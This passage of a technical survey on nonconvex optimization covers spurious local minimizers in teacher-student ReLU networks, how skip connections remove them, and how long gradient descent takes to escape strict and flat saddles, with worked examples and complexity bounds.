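When the student and teacher networks have equal width, training rarely ends at a spurious local minimizer in small networks but usually does in larger ones. If the student has one extra neuron, spurious minimizers become common only at considerably larger sizes. With two or more extra neurons, Safran and Shamir found none for students of up to 20 neurons. They conjectured that a sufficiently wide student has no spurious local minimizers.

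The frequencies also show that proving a spurious local minimizer exists can reveal little about how often training ends at one. For a teacher with 8 neurons and a student with 9, the theorem rests on the single run out of 1,000 that reached such a minimizer. When both networks had 20 neurons, 94% of runs reached one.

### Neurons that point the wrong way

The six-neuron trap is part of a larger pattern. In *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026) sorted the minimizers by how many student neurons are anti-aligned, meaning that they point away from their targets. The six-neuron trap has one anti-aligned neuron.

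Their method works because the loss depends only on the inner products between student vectors and between student and teacher vectors. They derived equations for how these inner products change during training. Simulations suggested that the student neurons split into an anti-aligned group and an aligned group, with nearly equal inner products within each type of pair. If this symmetry is exact, the conditions for a critical point at equal width reduce to 11 equations, whatever the input dimension. Each number of anti-aligned neurons gives a separate solution with its own loss.

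In 10,000 simulated runs, the final losses clustered at these separate predicted levels. With inputs of 196 to 784 dimensions and random teachers, the clusters were wider but stayed centered on the predicted values. Huang and colleagues solved the equations numerically and assumed the symmetry, which their simulations support, so this result is less rigorous than the computer-assisted certificate.

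The network stays trapped because, when a neuron points the wrong way, the aligned neurons shift to cover the part of the teacher's output that it leaves out. The gradient then vanishes, and turning the misplaced neuron back slightly no longer reduces the error. As the number of anti-aligned neurons grows, the others must compensate more, until the arrangement becomes unstable.

The pattern depends on the activation function. Huang and colleagues also found anti-aligned neurons with leaky ReLU, which has a slight slope where ReLU is flat, but found none in a few runs with a smooth S-shaped activation.

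### One or two extra neurons

Huang and colleagues then widened the student network. For a teacher with 17 neurons, the next table gives the percentage of 10,000 random starts that ended with each number of anti-aligned neurons. Zero anti-aligned neurons corresponds to a global minimizer.

| Anti-aligned neurons | 17 student neurons | 18 student neurons | 19 student neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
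| 1 | 27.52% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
| 4 | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0% |

With one extra neuron, the family of spurious minimizers with a single anti-aligned neuron disappears, and Huang and colleagues found no stable solution of its equations. Families with two or more anti-aligned neurons remain. The extra neuron is active in these minimizers, so they are not just the old ones with an idle neuron added.

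The old minimizers become unstable when a neuron is added. Huang and colleagues added an idle neuron to a spurious minimizer of an equal-width network, nudged all the weights and continued training. The weights moved away from the minimizer, whereas at equal width they stayed close to it. This fits an earlier theorem by Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), which shows that, under a condition on the lengths of the weight vectors, splitting one neuron of such a minimizer into two creates a direction of negative curvature, so the minimizer becomes a strict saddle.

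The exact benefit of the second extra neuron is uncertain. In their comparison of training methods, Huang and colleagues report that gradient descent reached a global minimizer in 64% of runs with one extra neuron and 77.5% with two, compared with 59% and 99.6% in the table. Safran and Shamir's figures for a 17-neuron teacher also differ somewhat from the table's, perhaps partly because they chose the starting weights differently. With two extra neurons, only 36 of the 10,000 runs in the table ended at a spurious minimizer, so 1,000 runs without one are weak evidence that none exists.

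### A trap that survives at every width

Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026) show in *Removing Spurious Minima for Planar Features by Skip Connections* that adding neurons to the student, even a large number, does not always remove every spurious local minimizer. Their teacher has two inputs and three neurons, with weight vectors of length 1 at angles of 0°, 150° and 240°. For this teacher, the loss has a spurious local minimizer whenever the student has three or more neurons.

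The three-neuron student at the trap has these approximate weights:

| Student neuron | Angle | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320° | 1.000 |
| 2 | 190° | 1.391 |
| 3 | 65° | 0.604 |

The loss there is about $0.0042$, compared with $0.97$ for a student that always outputs zero. Zimmermann and colleagues certified the minimizer much as Safran and Shamir had, but they bounded the curvature from below throughout a small box around the candidate. The proof checker Lean verified the arithmetic exactly. They also proved, without any numerical estimate, that the loss is positive. The teacher's output has a crease where its 0° neuron switches on, and no student in the box has a neuron with a crease in the same place, so the student and teacher cannot compute the same function.

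To see why the trap survives widening, imagine adding a very short new neuron at angle $\theta$, and let $r(\theta)$ be the resulting change in loss per unit of length. At a local minimizer, $r$ and its slope are both zero at the angle of every student neuron. Now split a neuron of length $s$ into two halves and turn them apart by a small angle $\delta$ on either side. To leading order, the loss changes by

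$$\frac{1}{2}\, s\, \delta^2\, r''(\theta).$$

If $r''(\theta)$ is negative, the two halves of a split neuron can lower the loss by turning apart, so the split turns the local minimizer into a saddle. If it is positive, turning them apart raises the loss. Zimmermann and colleagues prove that it is positive at the third neuron of their spurious local minimizer, so splitting that neuron into any number of copies that keep its direction and total length still gives a local minimizer.

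A short new neuron could still reduce the loss if it were placed at an angle where $r$ is negative. When the teacher's vectors have length 1, the values of $r$ at the teacher's angles add up to $-2F$ at any critical point where every student neuron has positive length. If $F$ is positive, $r$ is therefore negative for at least one of those angles. The widened student has no neuron there, because all of its neurons share three other angles.

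With four or more neurons, a path leads out of the trap without raising the loss. One copy of the third neuron can shrink to zero while another copy grows by the same amount, which leaves the output unchanged. The first copy can then grow again at the angle where $r$ is negative. Gradient descent does not follow this path from the trap, because the gradient is zero along the part where the loss is constant. Zimmermann and colleagues do not estimate how often a random start leads to the trap. A wide student would reach it only if all its neurons collected at three angles.

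### How a skip connection removes the traps

A skip connection passes a signal around a layer. In this case it adds a term $b \cdot x$ to the student's output, where training adjusts the vector $b$ along with the other weights. The reason it helps is the identity

$$\mathrm{relu}(z) = \frac{|z|}{2} + \frac{z}{2}.$$

Applied to every neuron, it splits the network's output into a sum of absolute values, which is the same at $x$ and $-x$, and a linear function, which changes sign. Gaussian inputs make $x$ and $-x$ equally likely, so the product of the two parts averages to zero and the loss splits as well:

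$$F = C + \frac{1}{8}\|D\|^2, \qquad C = \frac{1}{8}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_i |w_i \cdot x| - \sum_j |v_j \cdot x|\Big)^2\Big], \qquad D = \sum_i w_i - \sum_j v_j.$$

Without a skip connection, the student must fit both parts with the same weight vectors. At a critical point of $F$, the derivatives of the two terms must cancel. The derivative of $\|D\|^2/8$ with respect to each $w_i$ is $D/4$, so the derivative of $C$ must be $-D/4$.

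For the three-neuron trap, $D$ is approximately $(0.014, 0.027)$. It contributes only about $0.0001$ of the $0.0042$ loss, but its gradient keeps the student from moving. With a skip connection, $b$ can absorb any linear mismatch, so the loss is just $C$. Nothing then cancels the derivative $-D/4$, so the point is not critical and descent can continue.

This argument removes one trap, but minimizing $C$ could have traps of its own. Zimmermann and colleagues prove that it has none under the following conditions:

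- The teacher's neurons have positive output weights, and their weight vectors all lie in one plane, although the input may have any number of dimensions.
- The student has at least as many neurons as the teacher.
- The student's output weights are not negative at the local minimizer in question.
- The loss is the average over Gaussian inputs.

Every such local minimizer then has zero loss. The proof first shows that all the student's active neurons lie in the teacher's plane. Because $|w \cdot x|$ is the same for $w$ and $-w$, only the line through each vector matters. At a spurious minimizer, the student's and teacher's lines would have to alternate around the circle, which is impossible if the student has more neurons than the teacher. If they have the same number of neurons, Zimmermann and colleagues construct a direction of negative curvature, so the point is not a local minimizer.

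Safran and Shamir's six-neuron spurious local minimizer also has a nonzero $D$, about $-0.06$ on axis 1 and $0.01$ on the others, so a skip connection would let the student escape it too. But the theorem requires the teacher's vectors to lie in a plane, which six orthogonal vectors do not, so it does not rule out other spurious minimizers for that teacher. Zimmermann and colleagues conjecture that the planar condition is unnecessary.

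A weaker result holds for finite data. A local minimizer must have zero loss if it is the lowest point within a fixed radius and the inputs approximate a Gaussian distribution closely enough for that radius. These results do not cover networks with more hidden layers, and they do not show that gradient descent converges quickly, or at all.

### Why wide networks can have traps and still train well

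The networks discussed so far have no biases, the constants that a neuron adds before applying its activation, so every ReLU neuron switches on at a boundary through the origin, in the middle of the data. With biases, spurious local minimizers are much easier to construct.

Take three data points, $(-1, 1)$, $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$, and a student of any width $n \ge 2$ with one input:

$$g(x) = c + \sum_{i=1}^n a_i\, \mathrm{relu}(w_i x + b_i).$$

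Two neurons are enough for a perfect fit, because $|x| = \mathrm{relu}(x) + \mathrm{relu}(-x)$. Suppose instead that $c = 2/3$ and that every $a_i = 0$, $w_i = 1$ and $b_i = 2$. All the neurons then switch on at $x = -2$, outside the data, and small changes in the weights keep the switching points outside, so the student's output on the data remains a straight line. The best straight-line fit is the constant $2/3$, with a total squared error of $2/3$, so no small change can reduce the error. These parameters are therefore a spurious local minimizer for every $n \ge 2$.

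Christof and Kowalczyk (2024) proved the far more general result that deep networks whose activation function has a straight piece have spurious local minimizers for every target that is not affine (linear plus a constant). Ding, Li and Sun showed that spurious local minimizers can also exist with smooth activations, however wide the network is.

Nonlinearity alone does not force a network to have spurious local minimizers. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, study tree tensor networks, a nonlinear generalization of deep linear networks. In these networks, every local minimizer with the smallest possible norm is global if the network can represent the target. They also note that researchers have proved a weaker property for many kinds of neural network, though only when the networks are extremely wide. In such networks,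 every point that is not optimal has a path to a lower loss along which the loss never rises.

The three-point example satisfies this weaker property despite its trap. Because every $a_i$ is zero, the neurons can change without affecting the output. One can become $\mathrm{relu}(x)$ and another $\mathrm{relu}(-x)$, and raising their output weights then lowers the error. Gradient descent started exactly at the trap does not take this path.

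A random start is also unlikely to be near this trap. If the $w_i$ and $b_i$ are independent standard Gaussian numbers, a neuron's switching point lies outside the interval from $-1$ to $1$ with probability $1/2$. All $n$ switching points lie outside, making the student's output a straight line on the data, with probability $2^{-n}$. This is about $0.06$ for 4 neurons and about $10^{-30}$ for 100. The trap exists at every width, but the share of starts in this region halves with each added neuron. Descent that starts elsewhere could still enter the region later.

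Theorems about successful training likewise depend on where training starts. Du and colleagues (2019), cited by Zimmermann and colleagues, proved that gradient descent from a random start fits the training data if the network is wide enough and the data meet certain conditions. In such a network, each neuron's weights need to change only a little to fit the data, and the loss along the way behaves almost like a convex function. Descent never reaches any spurious minimizers that lie elsewhere. Other theory shows that gradient methods reach a global minimizer in the limit of infinite width under suitable conditions, but according to Huang and colleagues, it gives little guidance on how wide a real network must be.

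## Strict saddles and the time it takes to leave them

A strict saddle has a direction in which the objective curves downward, so gradient descent should drift away from it instead of settling there as it does at a spurious local minimizer. It does drift away from almost every starting point, but leaving can take anywhere from a few steps to more steps than any computer could run.

### Leaving one saddle

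Take $f(x, y) = \tfrac{1}{2}(x^2 - y^2)$, whose gradient is $(x, -y)$ and whose only critical point is a strict saddle at the origin. With step size $0.1$, each step of gradient descent multiplies $x$ by $0.9$ and $y$ by $1.1$. From the start $(1, 10^{-6})$, the $y$-coordinate after $k$ steps is $10^{-6} \times 1.1^k$, which reaches $1$ when

$$k = \frac{\ln 10^6}{\ln 1.1} \approx 145.$$

For most of that time the run appears to have converged. The objective stays within $0.01$ of its value at the saddle from step 19 to step 124. The gradient norm falls below $0.01$ at step 44, so a program that stops at that threshold would return a point near the saddle.

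The wait grows only logarithmically as the start gets closer to the $x$-axis, with each tenfold reduction in distance adding 24 steps. A wait of a million steps would need a starting $y$ of about $10^{-41393}$. If the starting $y$ is uniformly random between $-1$ and $1$, the average wait is about 10 steps. The iterates converge to the saddle only if $y$ starts at exactly zero.

### Why almost no start converges to a strict saddle

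Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016) proved in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* that the same thing happens at strict saddles in general. Their theorem assumes that $f$ has continuous second derivatives and that its gradient is Lipschitz with constant $L$, meaning that moving a distance $r$ changes the gradient by at most $Lr$. If the step size $\eta$ is below $1/L$, the set of starting points from which gradient descent converges to a given strict saddle has measure zero, or no volume. A starting point drawn from any distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian, therefore has probability zero of leading to that saddle.

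The proof studies the map $g(x) = x - \eta \nabla f(x)$, which takes each iterate to the next. Near a critical point, $g$ stretches distances along Hessian eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues, as it does along $y$ in the example above. If $f$ is exactly quadratic, the iterates converge to the saddle only from starting points with no component along these eigenvectors. Such points form a subspace with at least one dimension fewer than the whole space.

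For other functions, the stable manifold theorem from dynamical systems gives a curved version of that subspace. Near a strict saddle, every point whose iterates stay nearby forever lies on a smooth surface. Its dimension is the number of nonnegative Hessian eigenvalues, which is less than the dimension of the whole space, so the surface also has zero volume.

Starts far from the saddle need one more argument. If such a start converges to the saddle, its iterates come close after some number $k$ of steps and stay close, so $k$ steps of $g$ carry the start onto the surface. The step-size condition keeps the set of these starts small. If $g(x) = g(y)$, then

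$$\|x - y\| = \eta\,\|\nabla f(x) - \nabla f(y)\| \le \eta L\,\|x - y\|,$$

and since $\eta L < 1$, this forces $x = y$. So $g$ never merges two points, and it has a smooth inverse. Applying the inverse $k$ times to a surface of zero volume gives another set of zero volume, and so does combining these sets over all $k = 0, 1, 2, \dots$

The function $\tfrac{1}{2}x^2 + \tfrac{1}{4}y^4 - \tfrac{1}{2}y^2$, an example from Lee and colleagues, has a strict saddle at the origin and minimizers at $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$. Some distant starts converge to the saddle, although Lee and colleagues list only those on the $x$-axis. A step with $\eta = 0.1$ changes $y$ to $1.1y - 0.1y^3$, which is zero at $y = \sqrt{11} \approx 3.32$, so a start on that line jumps onto the $x$-axis in one step. Starts on infinitely many other lines, with $|y|$ between $3.32$ and $4.58$, reach the axis after two or more steps.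 All these lines together still have zero area, but the theorem does not cover this case because the gradient is not Lipschitz on the whole plane. *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (Panageas and Piliouras, 2016) treats the same function inside a region that descent never leaves. It also allows saddles that are not isolated, such as a whole curve of them.

Avoiding strict saddles does not amount to reaching a local minimizer. Lee and colleagues need two further conditions for that:

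- The iterates must converge to something. This holds, for example, if the critical points are isolated and the set where $f \le c$ is bounded for every $c$.
- Every critical point must be either a local minimizer or a strict saddle. On $f(x) = x^3$, an example from Musat and Boumal (2026), in *Gradient descent avoids strict saddles with a simple line-search method too*, small constant steps from a range of positive starts converge to the flat saddle at $0$.

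### Line search and random coordinates

In practice $L$ is usually unknown, so many programs choose each step size by backtracking. They try a large step and shrink it by a fixed factor until the objective drops by enough. The proof does not cover backtracking, because a tiny change in $x$ can change which step the program accepts. The map from one iterate to the next then has jumps, so the stable manifold theorem does not apply to it.

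In a result first posted in 2025, Musat and Boumal change the rule so that when the gradient is small, the search starts from the last accepted step size instead of returning to the large one. Near a critical point the step can then only shrink, and they show that it eventually stops changing, after which the usual argument for a constant step applies. The earlier steps could have used any of the candidate sizes, but there are only countably many of these, so the set of bad starts still has zero volume. The result holds for almost every initial step size and needs no Lipschitz gradient, but it does not cover the unmodified rule.

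Algorithms that make random choices need a different argument. Chen, Li and Li (2025), in *Randomized Coordinate Gradient Descent Almost Surely Escapes Strict Saddle Points*, studied a method that updates one random coordinate at each step. Choosing the coordinate at random does not move the iterate off a saddle, because every partial derivative is zero there. They prove that the method converges to a strict saddle only for a measure-zero set of pairs of starting point and coordinate sequence. The result requires a step size below $1/M$, where $M$ bounds the Hessian, and a Hessian with no zero eigenvalue at any strict saddle.

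Similar theorems hold for several other methods. *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points* (2017) covers block coordinate descent and mirror descent, among others. *On the Almost Sure Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Problems* (2020) covers stochastic gradient descent, which replaces the gradient with a noisy estimate. *Understanding Schedule-Free Methods in Nonconvex Optimization* (Chae and Kim, 2026) covers a recent method that averages its iterates instead of following a schedule of step sizes. This last result requires one random perturbation, which can be arbitrarily small.

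### Why avoidance gives no time limit

These theorems concern the limit after infinitely many steps. In the first example, a start at distance $10^{-41393}$ from the $x$-axis counts as avoiding the saddle, although it takes a million steps to leave. The theorems exclude the axis itself but do not bound the probability of starting, or later arriving, extremely close to it.

Du, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points*, begin with an objective that steers many starting points toward the axis. Far to the left it equals $-4x + y^2$, and near the origin it equals $x^2 - y^2$. With $\eta = 1/4$, each step on the slope moves $x$ right by $1$ and halves $y$. If gradient descent starts $1{,}000$ units away, $y$ has shrunk by a factor of about $2^{1000}$ when it reaches the saddle. Near the saddle $y$ grows by a factor of $1.5$ per step, so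 it needs about $1{,}700$ steps to return to its original size.

That delay is only proportional to the time spent on the slope, so an exponentially long delay would require an exponentially distant start, which Du and colleagues regard as unrealistic. They get a long delay from an ordinary start by putting many saddles in a row.

### A chain of saddles

Suppose gradient descent has to pass $d$ strict saddles, one for each coordinate. At the $k$-th saddle, the objective is $-b x_k^2$ in coordinate $k$, so $x_k$ grows. Every later coordinate $x_j$ contributes $a x_j^2$, with $a > b > 0$, so it shrinks toward zero. Once $x_k$ is large enough, the method moves on to the next saddle, where $x_{k+1}$ has to grow after shrinking at every earlier saddle.

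Let $T_k$ be the total number of steps up to the departure from saddle $k$. Each step before that multiplies $x_{k+1}$ by $1 - 2\eta a$, and each step after it multiplies $x_{k+1}$ by $1 + 2\eta b$. Making up for the shrinking takes at least $(a/b)\,T_k$ steps, because $\ln(1 - 2\eta a) \le -2\eta a$ and $\ln(1 + 2\eta b) \le 2\eta b$. Therefore

$$T_{k+1} \ge \Big(1 + \frac{a}{b}\Big) T_k,$$

and the total time grows exponentially with the number of saddles.

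The next table shows this for $a = 2$, $b = 1$ and $\eta = 1/8$, so each coordinate either halves or grows by a quarter at each step. Every coordinate starts at $0.5$, and the method leaves a saddle when the growing coordinate reaches $1$.

| Saddle | Growing coordinate on arrival | Steps spent there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.5$ | 4 |
| 2 | $0.03$ | 16 |
| 3 | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 66 |
| 4 | $6 \times 10^{-27}$ | 271 |
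| 5 | $2 \times 10^{-108}$ | 1,113 |
| 6 | $2 \times 10^{-443}$ | 4,570 |

Standard double-precision arithmetic has no positive number below about $5 \times 10^{-324}$, so on a real computer the sixth coordinate in the last row would round to zero and descent would never leave that saddle.

This simple version has jumps where one saddle's region meets the next. Du and colleagues join the regions with polynomials so that the second derivatives are continuous. They then reflect the chain in every coordinate, which gives $2^d$ copies and puts the saddles in the interior of the domain. Finally, they extend the function to all of space. Its values, and the rates at which its gradient and Hessian change, have bounds that grow only polynomially with $d$.

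For a uniformly random start in the cube $[-1, 1]^d$ and any step size up to $1/L$, they prove that gradient descent stays a constant distance from every local minimizer for a number of steps exponential in $d$. With their constants, $a = e$ and $b = 1$, it takes at least $(1 + e)^{d-1}$ steps, which is about 136,000 for 10 coordinates and $9 \times 10^{27}$ for 50. Other starting distributions, including Gaussian ones, give similar results. The avoidance theorem still holds for this function, so gradient descent eventually reaches a local minimizer.

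The minimizers lie outside the cube of starting points, and Du and colleagues left open whether descent can be this slow when the minimizers lie inside it. They also point out that in structured problems, such as computing the square root of a matrix, gradient updates can avoid the saddles. *A Realistic Example in 2 Dimension that Gradient Descent Takes Exponential Time* (Zuo, 2020) gives a function of only two variables on which gradient descent can also take exponentially long.

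### Random perturbations

Descent is slow on the chain because each coordinate becomes tiny before it has to grow. A small random push at each saddle prevents this slowdown. In the example above, a push that leaves the growing coordinate at $0.01$ reduces the wait to 21 steps at both the third and the sixth saddle.

Ge and colleagues showed in 2015 that adding noise at every step lets gradient descent escape strict saddles in polynomial time. Their bound on the number of steps grows at least as fast as $d^4$, where $d$ is the dimension. *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently* (Jin, Ge and colleagues, 2017) reduced this dependence to a power of $\log d$, using only occasional noise.

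Their method looks for an approximate second-order point, which satisfies

$$\|\nabla f(x)\| \le \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad \lambda_{\min}\big(\nabla^2 f(x)\big) \ge -\sqrt{\rho\epsilon}.$$

Here $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue, and $\rho$ is the Lipschitz constant of the Hessian, which limits how fast the curvature can change. Leaving out constants and logarithms, perturbed gradient descent works as follows:

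1. Take ordinary gradient steps of size about $1/L$ until the gradient is shorter than about $\epsilon$.
2. Move to a random point in a ball of radius about $\epsilon/L$ around the current point.
3. Take about $L/\sqrt{\rho\epsilon}$ further gradient steps. If the objective has dropped by about $\sqrt{\epsilon^3/\rho}$, continue from there. Otherwise, return the point from before the random move.

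Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the starting value and the lowest value of $f$. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the method returns an approximate second-order point after at most a constant times

$$\frac{L\Delta}{\epsilon^2}\,\log^4\!\Big(\frac{dL\Delta}{\epsilon^2\delta}\Big)$$

steps. Apart from the logarithm, this is the standard bound for reaching a short gradient by ordinary descent, which may end at a saddle.

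The two bounds agree because the objective falls at the same average rate near a saddle as elsewhere. While the gradient is longer than $\epsilon$, each step lowers the objective by about $\epsilon^2/L$. An escape lowers it by about $\sqrt{\epsilon^3/\rho}$ over $L/\sqrt{\rho\epsilon}$ steps, which also comes to $\epsilon^2/L$ per step. The total drop cannot exceed $\Delta$, so the method must stop after about $L\Delta/\epsilon^2$ steps.

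The hard part is to show that the random point is unlikely to be a bad one, from which descent fails to escape in time. The bad points form a thin, possibly curved pancake inside the ball. If two points in the ball differ only along the direction of most negative curvature, descent widens the gap between them by a constant factor per step, as it did with $y$ in the first example, so they cannot both stay near the saddle. Jin and colleagues prove that at least one escapes if the initial gap is at least $\delta/(2\sqrt{d})$ times the ball's radius. The pancake is therefore at most $\delta/\sqrt{d}$ radii thick along that direction, so its share of the ball's volume is less than $\delta$.

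This is also why the dimension matters so little. The gap may start $\sqrt{d}$ times smaller, but it grows exponentially, so it makes up the difference in a number of steps proportional to $\log d$. Going from a thousand to a million dimensions multiplies the $\log^4$ factor by at most 16, but it multiplies $d^4$ by $10^{12}$. Jin and colleagues suspect that at least one factor of $\log d$ is unavoidable.

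Their comparison with other methods, for fixed $L$, $\rho$ and $\Delta$, includes these bounds on the number of steps:

| Method | What each step uses | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Noise at every step (2015) | gradient | polynomial in $d/\epsilon$ |
| Occasional noise (2017) | gradient | $\log^4(d)/\epsilon^2$ |
| Accelerated methods (2016) | gradient and Hessian-vector products | $\log(d)/\epsilon^{7/4}$ |
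| Cubic regularization (2006) | full Hessian | $1/\epsilon^{3/2}$ |

A Hessian-vector product is the Hessian times one chosen vector, and computing it often takes about as much work as computing a gradient. A step with the full Hessian can take far more work in high dimension, so the last row has the fewest steps but not always the least total work.

The noise already present in stochastic gradient descent may not be enough to escape a saddle, because it can be zero in the direction that leads down. Du and colleagues expect that without extra noise the method can take exponential time in the worst case. With extra noise, *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning* (2019) gives a bound of about $\epsilon^{-4}$ steps, multiplied by the dimension $d$ if the stochastic gradients are not Lipschitz.

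An approximate second-order point is guaranteed to be near a local minimizer only if the saddles are strict by a definite margin. Ma (2021), in *Why Do Local Methods Solve Nonconvex Problems?*, states this condition with three positive numbers $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$. At every point, the gradient has length at least $\alpha$, or the Hessian has an eigenvalue of $-\beta$ or less, or a local minimizer lies within distance $\gamma$. If $\epsilon$ is smaller than both $\alpha$ and $\beta^2/\rho$, an approximate second-order point satisfies neither of the first two alternatives, so it must lie within $\gamma$ of a local minimizer.

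When the curvature $\beta$ sets the required accuracy, the bound $L\Delta/\epsilon^2$ becomes $L\Delta\rho^2/\beta^4$, so dividing $\beta$ by 10 multiplies the bound by 10,000. A flat saddle would require $\beta = 0$, and the guarantee would no longer apply. Ma also notes that the strict-saddle condition is often hard to verify for a given function.

### The cost of an approximate second-order point

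When the Hessian is Lipschitz, accelerated methods need about $\epsilon^{-7/4}$ steps, which improves on the $\epsilon^{-2}$ bound for perturbed gradient descent. For years nobody knew whether a faster method existed, even for the easier task of finding a point with a small gradient. The best lower bound for methods that use only values and gradients was $\epsilon^{-12/7}$. Dongruo Zhou (2026), in *Sharp First-Order Lower Bounds for Higher-Order Smooth Nonconvex Optimization*, raised it to $\epsilon^{-7/4}$ for deterministic methods, using a hard function that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro helped to find. *Matching Lower Bounds for Randomized First-Order Methods in Hessian-Lipschitz Nonconvex Optimization* (2026) treats randomized methods.

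He and Jiang (2026) proved in *Gradient Descent Achieves $\mathcal{O}(\varepsilon^{-7/4})$ Convergence* that even plain gradient descent can reach a small gradient at this rate if its step sizes vary in the right way. But their method adds no noise, so if it starts exactly at a strict saddle, it immediately returns that saddle.

Qihao Zhou (2026), in *Near-Optimal Complexity of Finding Approximate Local Minima of Nonconvex Finite Sums*, settled most of the remaining question for approximate second-order points in November 2026. The objective there is an average of $n$ functions, such as the errors on $n$ data points. One query returns the value, the gradient and one Hessian-vector product of a single function in the average, so a full gradient costs $n$ queries. When $\Delta$ is large enough, and up to logarithmic factors, the number of queries that the best algorithm needs in the worst case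 is

$$n^{3/4} L^{1/2} \rho^{1/4} \Delta\, \epsilon^{-7/4} \quad \text{for } \epsilon \text{ below about } \frac{L^2}{n\rho}, \qquad n + \sqrt{n}\, L \Delta\, \epsilon^{-2} \quad \text{above it.}$$

The lower bounds also hold for randomized algorithms. With $n = 1$, the formula on the left becomes the $\epsilon^{-7/4}$ rate for a single function. Ignoring logarithms and constants, perturbed gradient descent is therefore slower than the optimal rate by a factor of about $\epsilon^{-1/4}$, which is 10 at $\epsilon = 10^{-4}$.

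The factor $\epsilon^{-7/4}$ comes from a hard function built as a long chain of coordinates. An algorithm must pass about $\sqrt{\rho}\,\Delta\,\epsilon^{-3/2}$ stages before the gradient becomes small, and a bridge of about $(L^2/\rho\epsilon)^{1/4}$ links joins each stage to the next. Multiplying these gives the rate for $n = 1$. For larger $n$, Qihao Zhou hides each link in one of the $n$ functions chosen at random, so finding it takes on the order of $n$ queries. The bridges must also be shorter by a factor of $n^{1/4}$ to satisfy the smoothness condition, so the total grows by a factor of $n^{3/4}$.

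With $n = 10{,}000$, this means the best algorithm needs about a tenth as much computation as the best single-function method run on full gradients. The result assumes that $L$ limits how fast the $n$ gradients change on average (more exactly, in mean square). If the limit has to hold for each function separately, the best known lower bound at high accuracy contains $\sqrt{n}$ instead of $n^{3/4}$, which leaves a gap of $n^{1/4}$ between the upper and lower bounds.

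## Flat saddles and why descent stalls near them

Descent leaves a strict saddle quickly once its displacement from the saddle has a small component along a direction of negative curvature, because that component grows by a constant factor at every step. A flat saddle has no such direction. The slope leading away from it shrinks faster than the distance to the saddle, so starting ten times closer can make the escape take ten, a hundred or a thousand times longer, depending on how flat the saddle is.

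### The order of a saddle

The standard picture of a flat saddle is the monkey saddle,

$$f(x,y) = x^3 - 3xy^2 = r^3 \cos 3\theta,$$

where $r$ is the distance from the origin and $\theta$ the angle. Three valleys, at 60°, 180° and 300°, alternate with three ridges. (A monkey riding on it would have room for two legs and a tail.) Its derivatives are

$$\nabla f = (3x^2 - 3y^2,\ -6xy), \qquad \nabla^2 f = \begin{pmatrix} 6x & -6y \\ -6y & -6x \end{pmatrix}.$$

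The gradient and the Hessian are both zero at the origin, as they are for a constant function or for $x^4 + y^4$, so a method that uses only these at the origin cannot find the valleys.

Starting slightly off the origin may not help much, because at distance $r$ the gradient has length only $3r^2$ and the Hessian has eigenvalues $6r$ and $-6r$. Perturbed gradient descent can stop at any approximate second-order point, and with $\rho = 6$ these include every point within $\sqrt{\epsilon/6}$ of the origin. For $\epsilon = 10^{-4}$, this is a disc of radius about $0.004$, where the objective is at most $7 \times 10^{-8}$ below its value at the saddle.

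The order of a saddle measures how flat it is. A saddle $\bar{x}$ has order $p$ if $p$ is the largest number for which some constant $C$ gives

$$f(y) \ge f(\bar{x}) - C\,\|y - \bar{x}\|^{p+1}$$

for all $y$ near $\bar{x}$. Anandkumar and Ge (2016), in *Efficient approaches for escaping higher order saddle points in non-convex optimization*, call any critical point that satisfies this inequality a $p$-th order local minimum. Strict saddles have order 1, the monkey saddle has order 2, and $x^2 - y^4$ has a saddle of order 3 at the origin.

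A function can decrease from a saddle only along a curve. In another example from Anandkumar and Ge, $x^2y + y^2$, the origin is a local minimum along every straight line through it. Along the parabola $y = -x^2/2$, however, the function equals $-x^4/4$, so the origin is a saddle of order 3.

### A product of weights

The effect of the order on running time is easiest to see in a loss with one number per layer:

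$$L(w_1, \dots, w_N) = \tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 w_2 \cdots w_N - 1)^2 = \tfrac{1}{2} - w_1 \cdots w_N + \tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 \cdots w_N)^2.$$

At the origin the loss is $\tfrac12$, and it can decrease nearby because of the term $-w_1 \cdots w_N$. For $N = 2$ this term gives the Hessian eigenvalues $1$ and $-1$, so the saddle is strict. For $N \ge 3$ every second derivative at the origin is zero, and the saddle has order $N - 1$.

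Gradient flow is gradient descent in continuous time, the limit of very small steps. Write $P$ for the product of the weights. Each weight then moves according to

$$\frac{dw_i}{dt} = (1 - P)\,\frac{P}{w_i}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{d(w_i^2)}{dt} = 2(1-P)P.$$

The right side of the second equation is the same for every $i$, so the differences $w_i^2 - w_j^2$ never change, and weights that start equal and positive stay equal. Their common value $w$ satisfies $dw/dt = (1 - w^N)\,w^{N-1}$, which is almost exactly $w^{N-1}$ while $w$ is small. Dividing by $w^{N-1}$ and integrating from the starting value $w_0$ to a later value $w_1$ gives the time

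$$T \approx \ln\frac{w_1}{w_0} \ \text{ for } N = 2, \qquad T \approx \frac{1}{N-2}\left(\frac{1}{w_0^{N-2}} - \frac{1}{w_1^{N-2}}\right) \ \text{ for } N \ge 3.$$

For $N \ge 3$, the time depends mostly on the starting value, and the choice of $w_1$ hardly matters. The table gives the time until the product reaches $0.5$, calculated with the factor $1 - w^N$.

| $N$ | Order of the saddle | Time from $w_0 = 0.01$ | Time from $w_0 = 0.001$ | Share of the run from 0.01 spent below 0.02 |
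|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4.6 | 6.9 | 15% |
| 3 | 2 | 99 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 4 | 3 | 5,000 | 500,000 | 75% |
| 5 | 4 | 333,000 | 330 million | 88% |

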